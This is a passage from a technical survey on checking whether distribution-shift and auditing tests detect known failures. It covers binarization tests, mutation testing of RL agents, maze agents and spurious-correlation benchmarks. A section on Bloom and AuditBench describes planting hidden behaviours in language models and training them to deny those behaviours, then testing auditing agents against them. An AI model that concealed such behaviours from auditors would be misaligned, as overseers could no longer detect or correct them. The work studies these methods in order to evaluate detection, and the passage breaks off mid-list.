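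Assuming the wrong rule can cause a large error. Suppose that abilities average out, so the agent in the example passes 73% of such questions, but the evaluator assumes that the weakest ability decides. The evaluator would then infer from the 73% success rate that the weakest ability exceeds the demand by 1, when it actually falls short by 1. A simulation can't reveal this error if the simulated agent and the evaluator's model use the same rule.

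An evaluator can make the check less circular by simulating agents with one rule, scoring them with another, and seeing how much the conclusions change. The division into two teams did something similar. Team A wrote rules in plain language without regard to Team B's formulas, and so produced the fraudsters and the agents whose success depended on colour or task type. The 20 agents in the workplace study could not have such flaws, because the model that generated them cannot represent them. The study's correlation of 0.92 is therefore not evidence that it would do better than Team B did on agents like those. Checks are even less circular if they use trained models with flaws that researchers added deliberately, or scripts in a real environment, since the environment then decides whether the scripts succeed.

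### Profiles of real agents

With real agents, evaluators usually have to judge a profile by how well it predicts new results. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, did this for a contest where 25 teams built agents for social situations such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2, and the teams wrote only the surrounding code. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each situation with the abilities they expected it to require, such as persuasion or negotiation. These labels then served as the demands in a measurement layout.

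The layout predicted scores about as well as linear regression, a much simpler method, and less well than XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For some agents, all three did worse than a baseline that always predicted the agent's average score in the data used for fitting, so the inferred strengths and weaknesses were a misleading guide to new situations. These agents may have behaved inconsistently, or the labels may have missed what affected their performance.

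Smith and colleagues therefore show profiles only for agents whose scores the layout predicted reasonably well, with an *R*² of at least 0.35, which means roughly that the squared error was at least 35% smaller than the baseline's. The filter removes profiles that clearly don't work, but agent 23 would have passed it easily with the wrong explanation. The researchers also kept only the labels that went with lower scores, so that every label would stand for a difficulty. This makes the profiles easier to read but removes the cases that might have shown a label was wrong.

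A few scripted agents would provide a more direct check. For example, an agent that accepts the first price in every negotiation should get a low negotiation score. If it scored low on persuasion instead, the labels would not be separating the two abilities.

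## Planting a known failure in a real model

A script that accepts the first price in every negotiation is easy to understand, but evaluators want to test trained networks, which make mistakes that nobody wrote into them. For a more realistic check of a shift test, an evaluator can alter a trained model so that it certainly has the target failure, then run the test on it as usual. If the altered model passes, the test misses at least this version of the failure.

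### The binarization test

Researchers developed this idea for attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. A defence is a change to the classifier or its training meant to prevent this. Researchers evaluate a defence by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples within a fixed distance ε of each original picture. If the attack finds none, either the classifier is robust or the attack is too weak. Similarly, a model may pass a distribution-shift test because it is robust to the shift or because the test is too weak to expose its failures.

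*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to try any new attack on defences already known to be broken and on models deliberately built to be insecure, because it is easy to design an attack that never works on anything. It also recommends running the attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so if it fails, the researchers have applied it wrongly.

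Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the advice about insecure models into a standard procedure. They call it the binarization test because the altered classifier has only two possible answers. In most classifiers, all the layers but the last form a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer, the readout, turns those numbers into an answer. The test keeps the feature extractor and replaces the readout. For each picture, the procedure is:

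1. Make many slightly altered copies of the picture. Some of them, the inner copies, lie well within distance ε of the original. The others, the boundary copies, lie exactly at distance ε.
2. Pass the original and all the copies through the unchanged feature extractor.
3. Train a new readout to answer 0 for the original and the inner copies and 1 for the boundary copies. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
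4. Rescale the readout so that its outputs are about as large as the original classifier's, because some weak attacks fail merely when outputs are very large or very small.
5. Run the original attack on the altered classifier and record whether it finds an input within ε that gets the answer 1.
6. Try about as many random inputs within ε as the attack tried, and record whether any of them gets the answer 1.

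A suitable input must exist, because every boundary copy is one. The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The success rate of the random search indicates how hard the task was. If the random search does almost as well as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is effective.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with better attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the remaining two.

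For one of the two, the original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted examples for 96% of the pictures. A coding error had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed the error and allowed the attack 75 steps instead of 20, it scored 1.0. The corrected attack reduced the real defence's accuracy from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

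The other defence included a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, which the original attack had ignored. The test for such defences has two versions: the attack must find planted examples that the detector accepts in one, and planted examples that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

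### What a pass leaves open

Better attacks eventually broke all 13 defences, so all 13 original evaluations were faulty. The binarization test caught 11 of them, or 85%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 96%.

One of the two faulty evaluations that passed misused a sound attack by searching for inputs that changed the classifier's answer instead of inputs that made the answer wrong. If the classifier had already misclassified a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The binarization test could not reveal this error because its altered classifier gets every original picture right by construction.

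In the other case the planted examples were too easy to find. Random search succeeded for more than 75% of the pictures, so even a poor attack could pass.

If an attack can't find the planted examples, which certainly exist, nobody should rely on it when it finds none in the real defence. Passing the test isn't sufficient, though, because the attack may still miss natural examples or the researchers may apply it wrongly.

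An attack needs to pass the binarization test only when it finds no adversarial examples. Four of the improved attacks still scored below 0.95 although they had broken the defences, and a real adversarial example is enough to show that a defence is vulnerable. Shift tests differ somewhat, because a policy can fail a level for reasons unrelated to the target failure.

The evaluator can make the planted examples harder to find by adding inner copies, or easier to find by adding boundary copies. Moving the line between the two answers closer to the boundary copies also makes the test harder, because it leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this with three attacks on one defence. The defence's accuracy had been 32.32% and 8.16% under the two weaker attacks and 0.71% under the stronger one. As the region shrank, the weaker attacks' test scores fell and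 the stronger attack's score stayed at 1.0.

They recommend starting with the hardest setting and relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the result with random search. Relaxing the setting this far gives even a weak attack a good chance of passing, so most of the evidence comes from the comparison with random search.

### Agents trained to pursue the proxy

For a policy, the planted failure can be a wrong goal. For example, a mouse that should find the cheese in a maze may have learned to go to the corner instead. The evaluator trains two groups of agents with the same network, learning algorithm and mazes, and puts the cheese in a random place each time. One group earns a reward only for reaching the corner and the other only for reaching the cheese.

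Without the random placement, an agent rewarded for reaching the corner might learn to look for cheese instead, and would then be useless as a positive control.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored agents by the proxy goal but did not train any to pursue it, so the corner-rewarded group would be new. They did train a version of the other group, using only distinguishing levels. Those agents can serve as negative controls, and they also show the highest score to expect, since some test mazes have no path to the cheese.

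The evaluator should first confirm that each agent has the intended goal, using mazes that are not part of the test. The test should then give every cheese-rewarded agent a better score than every corner-rewarded one. One agent of each kind is too few, because a worthless test would rank them correctly half the time. With five of each and no ties, a worthless test would have a 1 in 252 chance of separating the groups perfectly, because there are 252 ways to choose which five agents get the lowest scores.

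The two groups should also be about equally good at getting through mazes. Reaching a fixed corner is probably easier to learn than reaching a moving piece of cheese, so the corner-rewarded agents may become skilled sooner. The evaluator could check for this difference on levels with the cheese in the corner, and remove it by using agents saved at different points in training.

To follow the binarization test more closely, the evaluator could start with the actual policy under test, leave the layers that process its view of the maze unchanged, and retrain only the layers that choose its actions, so that it heads for the corner. The altered policy would process what it sees exactly as the original does. If the test missed the planted failure, unrealistic visual processing could not be the reason.

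### Mutation testing

Software engineers check a set of tests by deliberately introducing a small error into the program being tested, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and running the tests again. The altered program is called a mutant, and a test that fails because of the change is said to kill it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can kill those mutants.

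Retraining a reinforcement learning agent with a different random seed changes its behaviour even without a planted fault, so a difference between two agents doesn't prove that a test has found the fault. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *μPRL* by training every agent many times. They analysed 2,787 online posts and development records to find faults that programmers had run into, and sorted these into 48 types. They derived 15 kinds of mutation from these types and built eight of them into a tool. For example, the tool can shorten training, change how much the agent discounts later rewards, or change when it starts to learn.

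For each mutation, Thomas and colleagues trained ten ordinary agents and ten mutants, pairing them by random seed. A set of tests kills a mutant if the mutant fails them significantly more often than its partner does. The researchers left out mutants that failed in more than 90% of the training situations their partners had handled, because any test would catch those. They also left out mutations whose effect they couldn't detect even in the training situations. Changing the training procedure doesn't always create a detectable flaw. For one algorithm on the simplest task, only 10% of the altered settings had a detectable effect on average.

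They then compared weak and strong sets of tests, where each test was a starting situation for an episode. For the weak set, they ran the ordinary agent from 200 random starts and kept the 50 in which it stayed furthest from failing. For the strong set, they trained a neural network to predict failures and used it to pick 100 starts in which the agent would probably fail. The table gives the average share of mutants that each set killed.

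| Task | Learning algorithm | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Landing a spacecraft | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car | TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | TQC | 5% | 10% |

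The weak tests missed 97% of the faulty parking agents trained with TQC. On the humanoid robot, even the strong tests missed most of the faulty agents. Thomas and colleagues define "sensitivity" as the relative gap between the two sets, which is 100% for the humanoid agents trained with SAC because the weak tests caught none. The strong tests caught only 17% of those faulty agents, which is their sensitivity in the usual sense. The strong sets were also twice as large as the weak ones, which makes a significant difference easier to detect, so part of the gap may come from size alone.

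RLMutation, an earlier tool, produced mutants that were much easier to catch. The weak tests killed between 83% and 100% of them on the pole and spacecraft tasks, and the strong tests did hardly any better. A developer who relied on these mutants would have concluded that the weak tests were good enough.

Mutation testing needs to be adapted before it can check a shift test. Most of the faults in *μPRL* make an agent generally worse without giving it a particular wrong goal. The fault closest to a shift failure starts every training episode in the same state, which can make an agent overfit to what it sees from there, but it is one of the seven mutations that Thomas and colleagues did not implement. An evaluator could write more suitable mutations, such as erasing the coin from the agent's view in CoinRun or keeping the coin in one place throughout training.

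The filter for undetectable mutations also has to change. An agent that has learned only to run right does well on the training levels, so a filter based on those levels would discard it as no different from a sound agent. The evaluator should look for the flaw on separate levels that distinguish the two agents.

### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can give a language model a known behaviour by instructing it or by training it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) used instructions to check a tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour such as flattery. The researcher describes the behaviour, and other language models invent suitable scenarios, play the user's part and score each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

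Nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters people, so the tool's figures can't be checked against a true rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote ten secret instructions, each telling a Claude model to behave in one odd way, such as becoming more cheerful as the conversation goes on. For each behaviour, they ran 50 conversations with the instruction and 50 without it, and repeated this three times. The scoring model couldn't see the instruction. The instructed model scored clearly higher on nine of the ten behaviours.

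The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the conversations and found that the model promoted itself about as often without the instruction as with it. The tool was therefore right not to separate the two versions, because the supposed negative control also had the failure. Some of the other controls weren't clean either. According to one of the tool's automatic summaries, about 40% of the uninstructed model's conversations showed a worrying degree of emotional attachment. A false-alarm rate based on that model would include some correct detections.

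Gupta and colleagues gave the instructed model and the tool the same description of the behaviour. The planted behaviour therefore matched that description more closely than natural behaviour probably would. A model might flatter people in ways the description doesn't cover, and this experiment doesn't show whether the tool can detect that flattery.

How well the tool worked also depended on which model played the user. With GPT-5 in that role, the instructed and uninstructed models differed by only 1 point on growing cheerfulness, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user. Anyone who changes the model that plays the user should repeat the check.

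The scores also needed checking. On 40 conversations that people had scored by hand, the rankings from Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the human rankings, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75. Gupta and colleagues had improved the scoring instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two do better than the other models tested.

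In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used training to plant one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treat everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claims to work there can't observe it.

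The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained every model further, using one of two methods, so that the models wouldn't admit the behaviour when asked. In tests of 50 scenarios per model, all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

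Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model without being told its behaviour and finished with ten guesses at what it was. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Averaged over the tool sets, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations.

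The best tool also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of all runs. With a tool that made the model continue many fragments of plain text, it succeeded in 58.0% of all runs and 86.6% of runs on the easiest type. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the success rate. A researcher who tested only document-trained models would have been far too confident in the text tool.

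Some of this difference may exist because the researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and all 12 had the same kind of further training as the easiest type. That can't explain the whole gap, since the 12 included equal numbers of document-trained and conversation-trained models.

With ten guesses, the investigator could also be right by chance, especially about common faults such as flattery. One could measure how often this happens by running the same investigation on the original Llama and counting how often the guesses include each of the 14 behaviours. The original Llama would serve the same purpose as random search in the binarization test.

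### Planted and natural failures

The main objection to all these methods is that a planted failure may be cruder than a natural one, or easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection about their own models, citing Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow training of this kind changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that emerged gradually from broad training might be spread more widely and harder to find.

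One of their successful audits shows how planting a behaviour can leave a clue. When a tool made a model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to discover that the model favoured Anthropic's researchers. The invented users came from the training conversations that had planted the behaviour, so a model that had become biased in some other way might not have produced them.

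A planted failure can also be harder to find than a natural one. In the binarization test, an attack that would easily break the real defence could miss planted examples if they occupied a very small region. The AuditBench models had extra training not to admit their behaviour, whereas some models with natural faults may readily describe them. Sensitivity measured on planted failures can therefore be too high or too low.

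The objection is much weaker when a test misses a planted failure that is obvious by other means. If a maze test passes an agent that goes to the corner every time, we have little reason to expect it to catch one that goes there only occasionally. When the test catches the planted failure, the evaluator needs more evidence, and can start by planting a weaker version of the flaw.

Suppose a sound maze agent fails 10% of distinguishing levels for ordinary reasons, while a corner-seeking agent fails all of them. At the start of each episode, a computer gives control to the corner-seeking agent with probability *k* and otherwise to the sound one. The combined agent fails at a rate of *k* + (1 − *k*) × 10%. If the test flags any agent that fails at least 16 of 100 levels, the results are:

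| Episodes controlled by the corner-seeking agent | Average number of failures | Chance that the test flags the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4% |
| 2% | 11.8 | 13% |
| 5% | 14.5 | 38% |
| 10% | 19 | 81% |
| 20% | 28 | over 99% |

An evaluator who tried only the pure corner-seeking agent would report a sensitivity of 100%. The graded version shows that the test would usually miss an agent that goes to the wrong place in 5% of episodes. The graded version can still be misleading if real flaws aren't spread evenly over levels. The maze policy that Mini and colleagues studied was less likely to reach the cheese when it was far away, so an evaluator could build another series in which the corner-seeking agent takes control only when the cheese is beyond a certain distance.

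The evaluator can also plant the same failure by several methods, as in AuditBench, and set one aside while developing the test. If the test also works on that method, it probably doesn't depend on traces left by the others. In the maze, some corner-seeking agents could be trained with a reward for reaching the corner, some could be trained to imitate a script, and some could have only their last layers retrained. A test that caught only the imitators might be detecting other behavior copied from the script, such as always taking the shortest path.

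Taking faults from real records, as in *μPRL*, makes them more realistic, but the most direct way to check whether planted failures are realistic is to compare them with ones that arose in ordinary training. The binarization test does well on this comparison. In all 11 defences, evaluations that missed planted adversarial examples had also missed natural ones, and two of these defences had never been broken before. But all 13 original evaluations were faulty, so these cases can't show how often the test would reject a sound one.

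For policies, Langosco and colleagues produced a series of cases in which the failure arose naturally. They placed cheese near the top right corner of mazes and varied the size of the region where it could appear. Every agent was rewarded for reaching the cheese, so nobody planted the habit of going to the corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Scores on a shift test should improve gradually along this series. A test that separates only the planted extremes isn't sensitive enough for agents like these.

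Known natural failures can also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones somebody has found. In a small maze, the evaluator can avoid this problem by training many agents normally and running each one with the cheese in every possible position, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did for one maze layout. This shows which agents have the failure without relying on the shift test.

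## Checking a benchmark from the scores of many models

Researchers can run an agent through a small maze with the cheese in every position, but they can't do the equivalent for chest X-rays or photographs of wild animals, so they don't know which image classifiers have the target failure. But they often have the scores of hundreds or thousands of models on the same familiar and shifted data. If the shift penalises the failure, the scores of models that have it should fall more than those of other models, and researchers can compare the scores to see whether this happens.

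Most of this work deals with classifiers that rely on spurious features. The same arithmetic applies to a policy that has learned to follow a sign instead of looking for the exit.

### A shortcut that survives the shift

Suppose a model has to sort handwritten digits into low and high. A digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time in training and in every test, because some of the labels are wrong. Its colour predicts the label 90% of the time in training and 80% in the original test. The table compares a model that uses only shape with one that uses only colour, and adds two harsher tests.

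| Model | Training | Test, colour right 80% of the time | Test, colour right 70% | Test, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows colour | 90% | 80% | 70% | 10% |

A two-sample test on colours and labels together could detect the shift from 90% to 80%, but the model that takes the shortcut still scores 5 points higher than the one that doesn't. It would score lower only if colour were right less than 75% of the time. Its 10-point drop suggests that it relies on something that has become less reliable, but an evaluator who ranks models by their test scores would still recommend it.

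Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, used three versions of ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first version, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. Models did badly only on the third, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

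### How far the shortcut has to weaken

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. It calls a dataset misspecified if it is meant to test for this but its shift doesn't harm models that use such features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition in words: outside training, the spurious correlation must either reverse or become weak enough compared with the noise.

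How weak is weak enough depends on the model. The 75% threshold applies to a model that follows only colour, but most trained models combine several features. In a simple version with two features, the correct answer *y* is +1 or −1. The model sees a stable number that averages *μ*₁*y* and a spurious number that averages *μ*₂*y*, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. It multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and answers with the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

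Φ[(*w*₁*μ*₁ + *w*₂*μ*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *μ*₁ = 0.67 and *μ*₂ = 1.28, the stable feature alone is right 75% of the time and the spurious one 90%. The best weights in training are proportional to *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, and they give an accuracy of about 93%.

If the weights stay the same but the spurious feature is now right only 80% of the time, the combined model still gets about 86%, compared with 75% for a model that uses only the stable feature. The combined model falls below 75% only when the spurious feature is right less than about 66% of the time. On a test where the spurious feature is right 70% of the time, a model that uses only that feature would therefore score below the stable-feature model, but the combined model would score above it.

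Added noise can have the same effect without any change in the averages. If the noise in the spurious feature grows to about 2.4 times its training level, the combined model again drops to 75%, although the spurious feature alone is still right about 71% of the time. The correlation therefore has to weaken a great deal, but it doesn't have to reverse.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot many models, with accuracy on familiar data along one axis and accuracy on shifted data along the other, the points often lie close to a rising line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. The formal version first converts each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The pattern holds if there is a positive number *a* and a small number *ε* such that

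|Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − *a* × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ *ε*

for every model.

The digits show why this pattern conflicts with a test for shortcuts. Imagine a series of models that follow colour on a share *k* of the pictures and shape on the rest. Their accuracy in training is 75 + 15*k* percent. If colour is right *q* percent of the time in the test, their accuracy there is 75 + (*q* − 75)*k*. Combining the two gives

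test accuracy = 75 + [(*q* − 75)/15] × (training accuracy − 75).

With *q* = 80, each extra point in training goes with an extra third of a point in the test. With *q* = 75, the line is flat, and with *q* = 60, each extra point in training goes with a test score one point lower. So for models that differ only in how much they use the shortcut, the line rises whenever the shortcut still works better than shape in the test.

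Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are misspecified as tests for spurious features. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A later study by the same lead author gives correlations for several of them. With the usual split between training and test data, the correlations for the DomainBed datasets are 0.81 for PACS, 0.89 for Terra Incognita and 0.95 for VLCS. For the WILDS datasets, they are 0.98 for CivilComments and either 0.99 or 0.80 for Camelyon, depending on which hospital supplies the test images. None of these datasets meets the condition for a test of spurious features, but the reversed version of ColoredMNIST, also from DomainBed, meets it by design.

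This could explain an older result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark with seven datasets and nine training methods, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on every dataset. Ordinary training minimises the average error and includes nothing designed to avoid shortcuts. Either the specialised methods didn't work or the tests were poorly suited to detecting that they did.

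Newer results on text favour the second explanation for at least one method. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) planted three kinds of shortcut in each of three datasets and compared ordinary training with IRM, which looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same across several sets of training data. In all nine cases, ordinary training scored higher on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but IRM scored higher when the shortcut was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Ranking the two methods by their scores on familiar data would therefore have given the wrong order for the reversed data in every case.

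### Another explanation for the line

Accuracy on the line can also mean that harmful shortcuts are rare. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) and John Miller and colleagues (2021) established the pattern, and many researchers have since interpreted it this way. Miller's *Accuracy on the Line* reports strong correlations for a wide range of models across quite different shifts, using satellite pictures, photographs from wildlife cameras, variants of two standard image collections, and a synthetic task about the position of objects. If models depended heavily on features that stop working elsewhere, at least some of these lines would probably slope downwards.

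These researchers and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues can both be right, because they are answering different questions. A rising line across many real sites can be very useful for predicting whether a better classifier will also be better at a new site, but it is poor evidence that the classifier doesn't use a particular shortcut, because the shortcut may have worked at all those sites. Stanford HAI describes a medical model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly by the chest tubes used to treat them. If most patients with collapsed lungs have tubes at every hospital, the model will score well everywhere and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

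A rising line can appear even when the shortcut does harm, if the models also differ in general skill. In this example, the strong models always read the feature they use correctly, while the weak ones read it correctly in 40% of pictures and guess in the rest.

| Model | Training | Test, colour right 70% of the time | Test, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, follows shape | 60% | 60% | 60% |
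| Weak, follows colour | 66% | 58% | 34% |
| Strong, follows shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Strong, follows colour | 90% | 70% | 10% |

When colour is right 70% of the time, strong and weak models both do worse by following it than by following the other feature. But the correlation between training and test accuracy across the four models is still 0.69, because both strong models beat both weak ones. The correlation becomes negative, at −0.58, only when colour is right 10% of the time. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, but among models of mixed skill it may disappear only after a large reversal.

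For the same reason, an evaluator of maze agents should compare only agents that do equally well when the cheese is in the corner, rather than plot agents from every stage of training together.

### Parts of a test where the relation reverses

A test set can contain some examples where a shortcut helps and others where it hurts. If the first kind is more common, the average rises with familiar accuracy and hides the second kind. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduce a method called OODSelect that searches for the second kind:

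1. Train many different models on the same data. The study used between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset.
2. Record which shifted examples each model gets right.
3. Choose how many examples to select, for instance 1,000.
4. Search for the set of that size on which the correlation between familiar accuracy and shifted accuracy is lowest.
5. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

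The search used 60% of the models, the choice among its results used another 20%, and the final measurement used the remaining 20%. A correlation below −0.3 counts as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset reported as reversed in each dataset. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Test set | Correlation on the whole set | Size of the subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
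|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

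Only the X-ray subset makes up more than half of its test set. The PACS subset is small. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few outlying models probably produced the negative figure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that switching to ranks doesn't change their conclusions, and they illustrate this with the X-rays, where it is true.

In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife camera pictures, the selected images include infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats. The images outside the selection, such as those of bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, resemble the training data. But unfamiliar appearance alone doesn't explain the reversals. When the researchers instead selected the images furthest from the training data, as measured by a separate neural network, the correlation was often still positive.

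The reversals also depend on what the models trained on. Vision-language models, which had not trained specifically on these datasets, had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected images. The researchers point out that this doesn't make those models robust, since the images may all have been equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to them.

### Whether the search could find reversals by chance

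A search through thousands of examples can easily reverse the order of two models, even if neither has a shortcut. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 pictures right, model B gets 70, and their mistakes are independent. Then only A is right on 24 of the pictures. Removing 11 of these puts B ahead by 70 to 69 on the remaining 89.

The reversals in OODSelect carried over to models that played no part in the search, which is good evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the reversals should have vanished, because a stronger new model would have no special reason to fail on the pictures where A happened to fail. On the X-rays, the reversals also survived, though they were weaker, when the final models had entirely different architectures from those in the search.

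However, the researchers split the models but not the images, so they measured the reversal on the same images they had chosen. The result therefore doesn't show that a similar group would turn up in a new test set. An evaluator could check this by running the search on half of the images, training a classifier to recognise the selected ones, and using it to pick images from the other half. If the correlation is also negative on those, the search has found a recognisable type of image.

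Wrong labels are another possible cause, and no check that uses new models would detect them. If an X-ray of a healthy chest is labeled diseased, an excellent model will always be marked wrong, while a model that guesses will be marked right half the time, so the better model scores lower. A search for reversals would tend to select such images. The chest X-rays also came from several sources with different annotation guidelines, so a model that learned one hospital's rules could score lower under another's without using any shortcut.

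Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues address this by looking at the images that models most often get wrong. They report correlations near zero for these images and conclude that their method distinguishes shortcuts from general difficulty and label noise. The correlation is near zero for many of the subsets, but in some datasets choosing difficult images is enough to make it negative. It is −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest X-rays. For hospital 5, the rank correlation is −0.74 on the 2,500 hardest images, compared with +0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

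In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that noisy data together with nuisance features can be enough to produce a negative relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. A negative relation therefore doesn't by itself prove that there is a shortcut.

The size of a subset can mislead too. Suppose that of 100 images, every model gets 60 right, and better models do better on 25 and worse on 15. Removing the 25 leaves 75 images with a negative correlation, but only 15 of them cause it, because the other 60 don't change the order of the models. The 77% figure for chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of the patients.

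Patient records offer some evidence of what the X-ray subset contains. "Pleural Other", a category for conditions of the lining around the lungs, makes up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, while the share of X-rays with no finding hardly changes. This difference is a lead for a doctor to follow up. Most of the other datasets have no such records, and AI models gave unreliable descriptions of the selected images. One description of VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, mentioned X-rays.

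An evaluator could estimate how much chance and bad labels contribute to a reversed subset by running the same search on a negative control. The control would simulate models that differ in skill but use no shortcuts, scored on a test with a realistic share of wrong labels. Its result would show how large a reversed subset can get without any spurious feature. If that were 5% of the images, a reversal in 30% of them with the real models would be much more convincing.

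One can also dispute the word "spurious", arguing that it doesn't apply to a feature that helps on the test as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that such a feature can look harmless on average while it harms particular groups. Whether a shift test should judge features by the average or by particular groups depends on the claim being tested. The average matters most if people will use the system mainly on common cases. But a claim that a medical model works for untreated patients could be false even if the model's average score is excellent.

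### When benchmarks disagree

Even when a test penalises shortcuts, another test for the same fault may rank models differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares published scores for 22 methods, most of them meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. The scores come from SubpopBench, a collection of benchmarks that Yuzhe Yang and colleagues released in 2023.

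These benchmarks divide their images or texts into groups and score a method by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A model that relies on the background does badly on water birds in front of land, even if its average accuracy is high.

DFR was the best of the 22 methods on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, which also tests for spurious features. Across all methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues rule out the explanation that one benchmark had become too easy to separate the methods, because scores varied about equally on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

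Small groups may be part of the reason. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on the worst group of NICO++. These scores match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, so the methods may have differed by only one answer each. The best-scoring method on Waterbirds also changed in those runs, from DFR to LISA.

They propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind:

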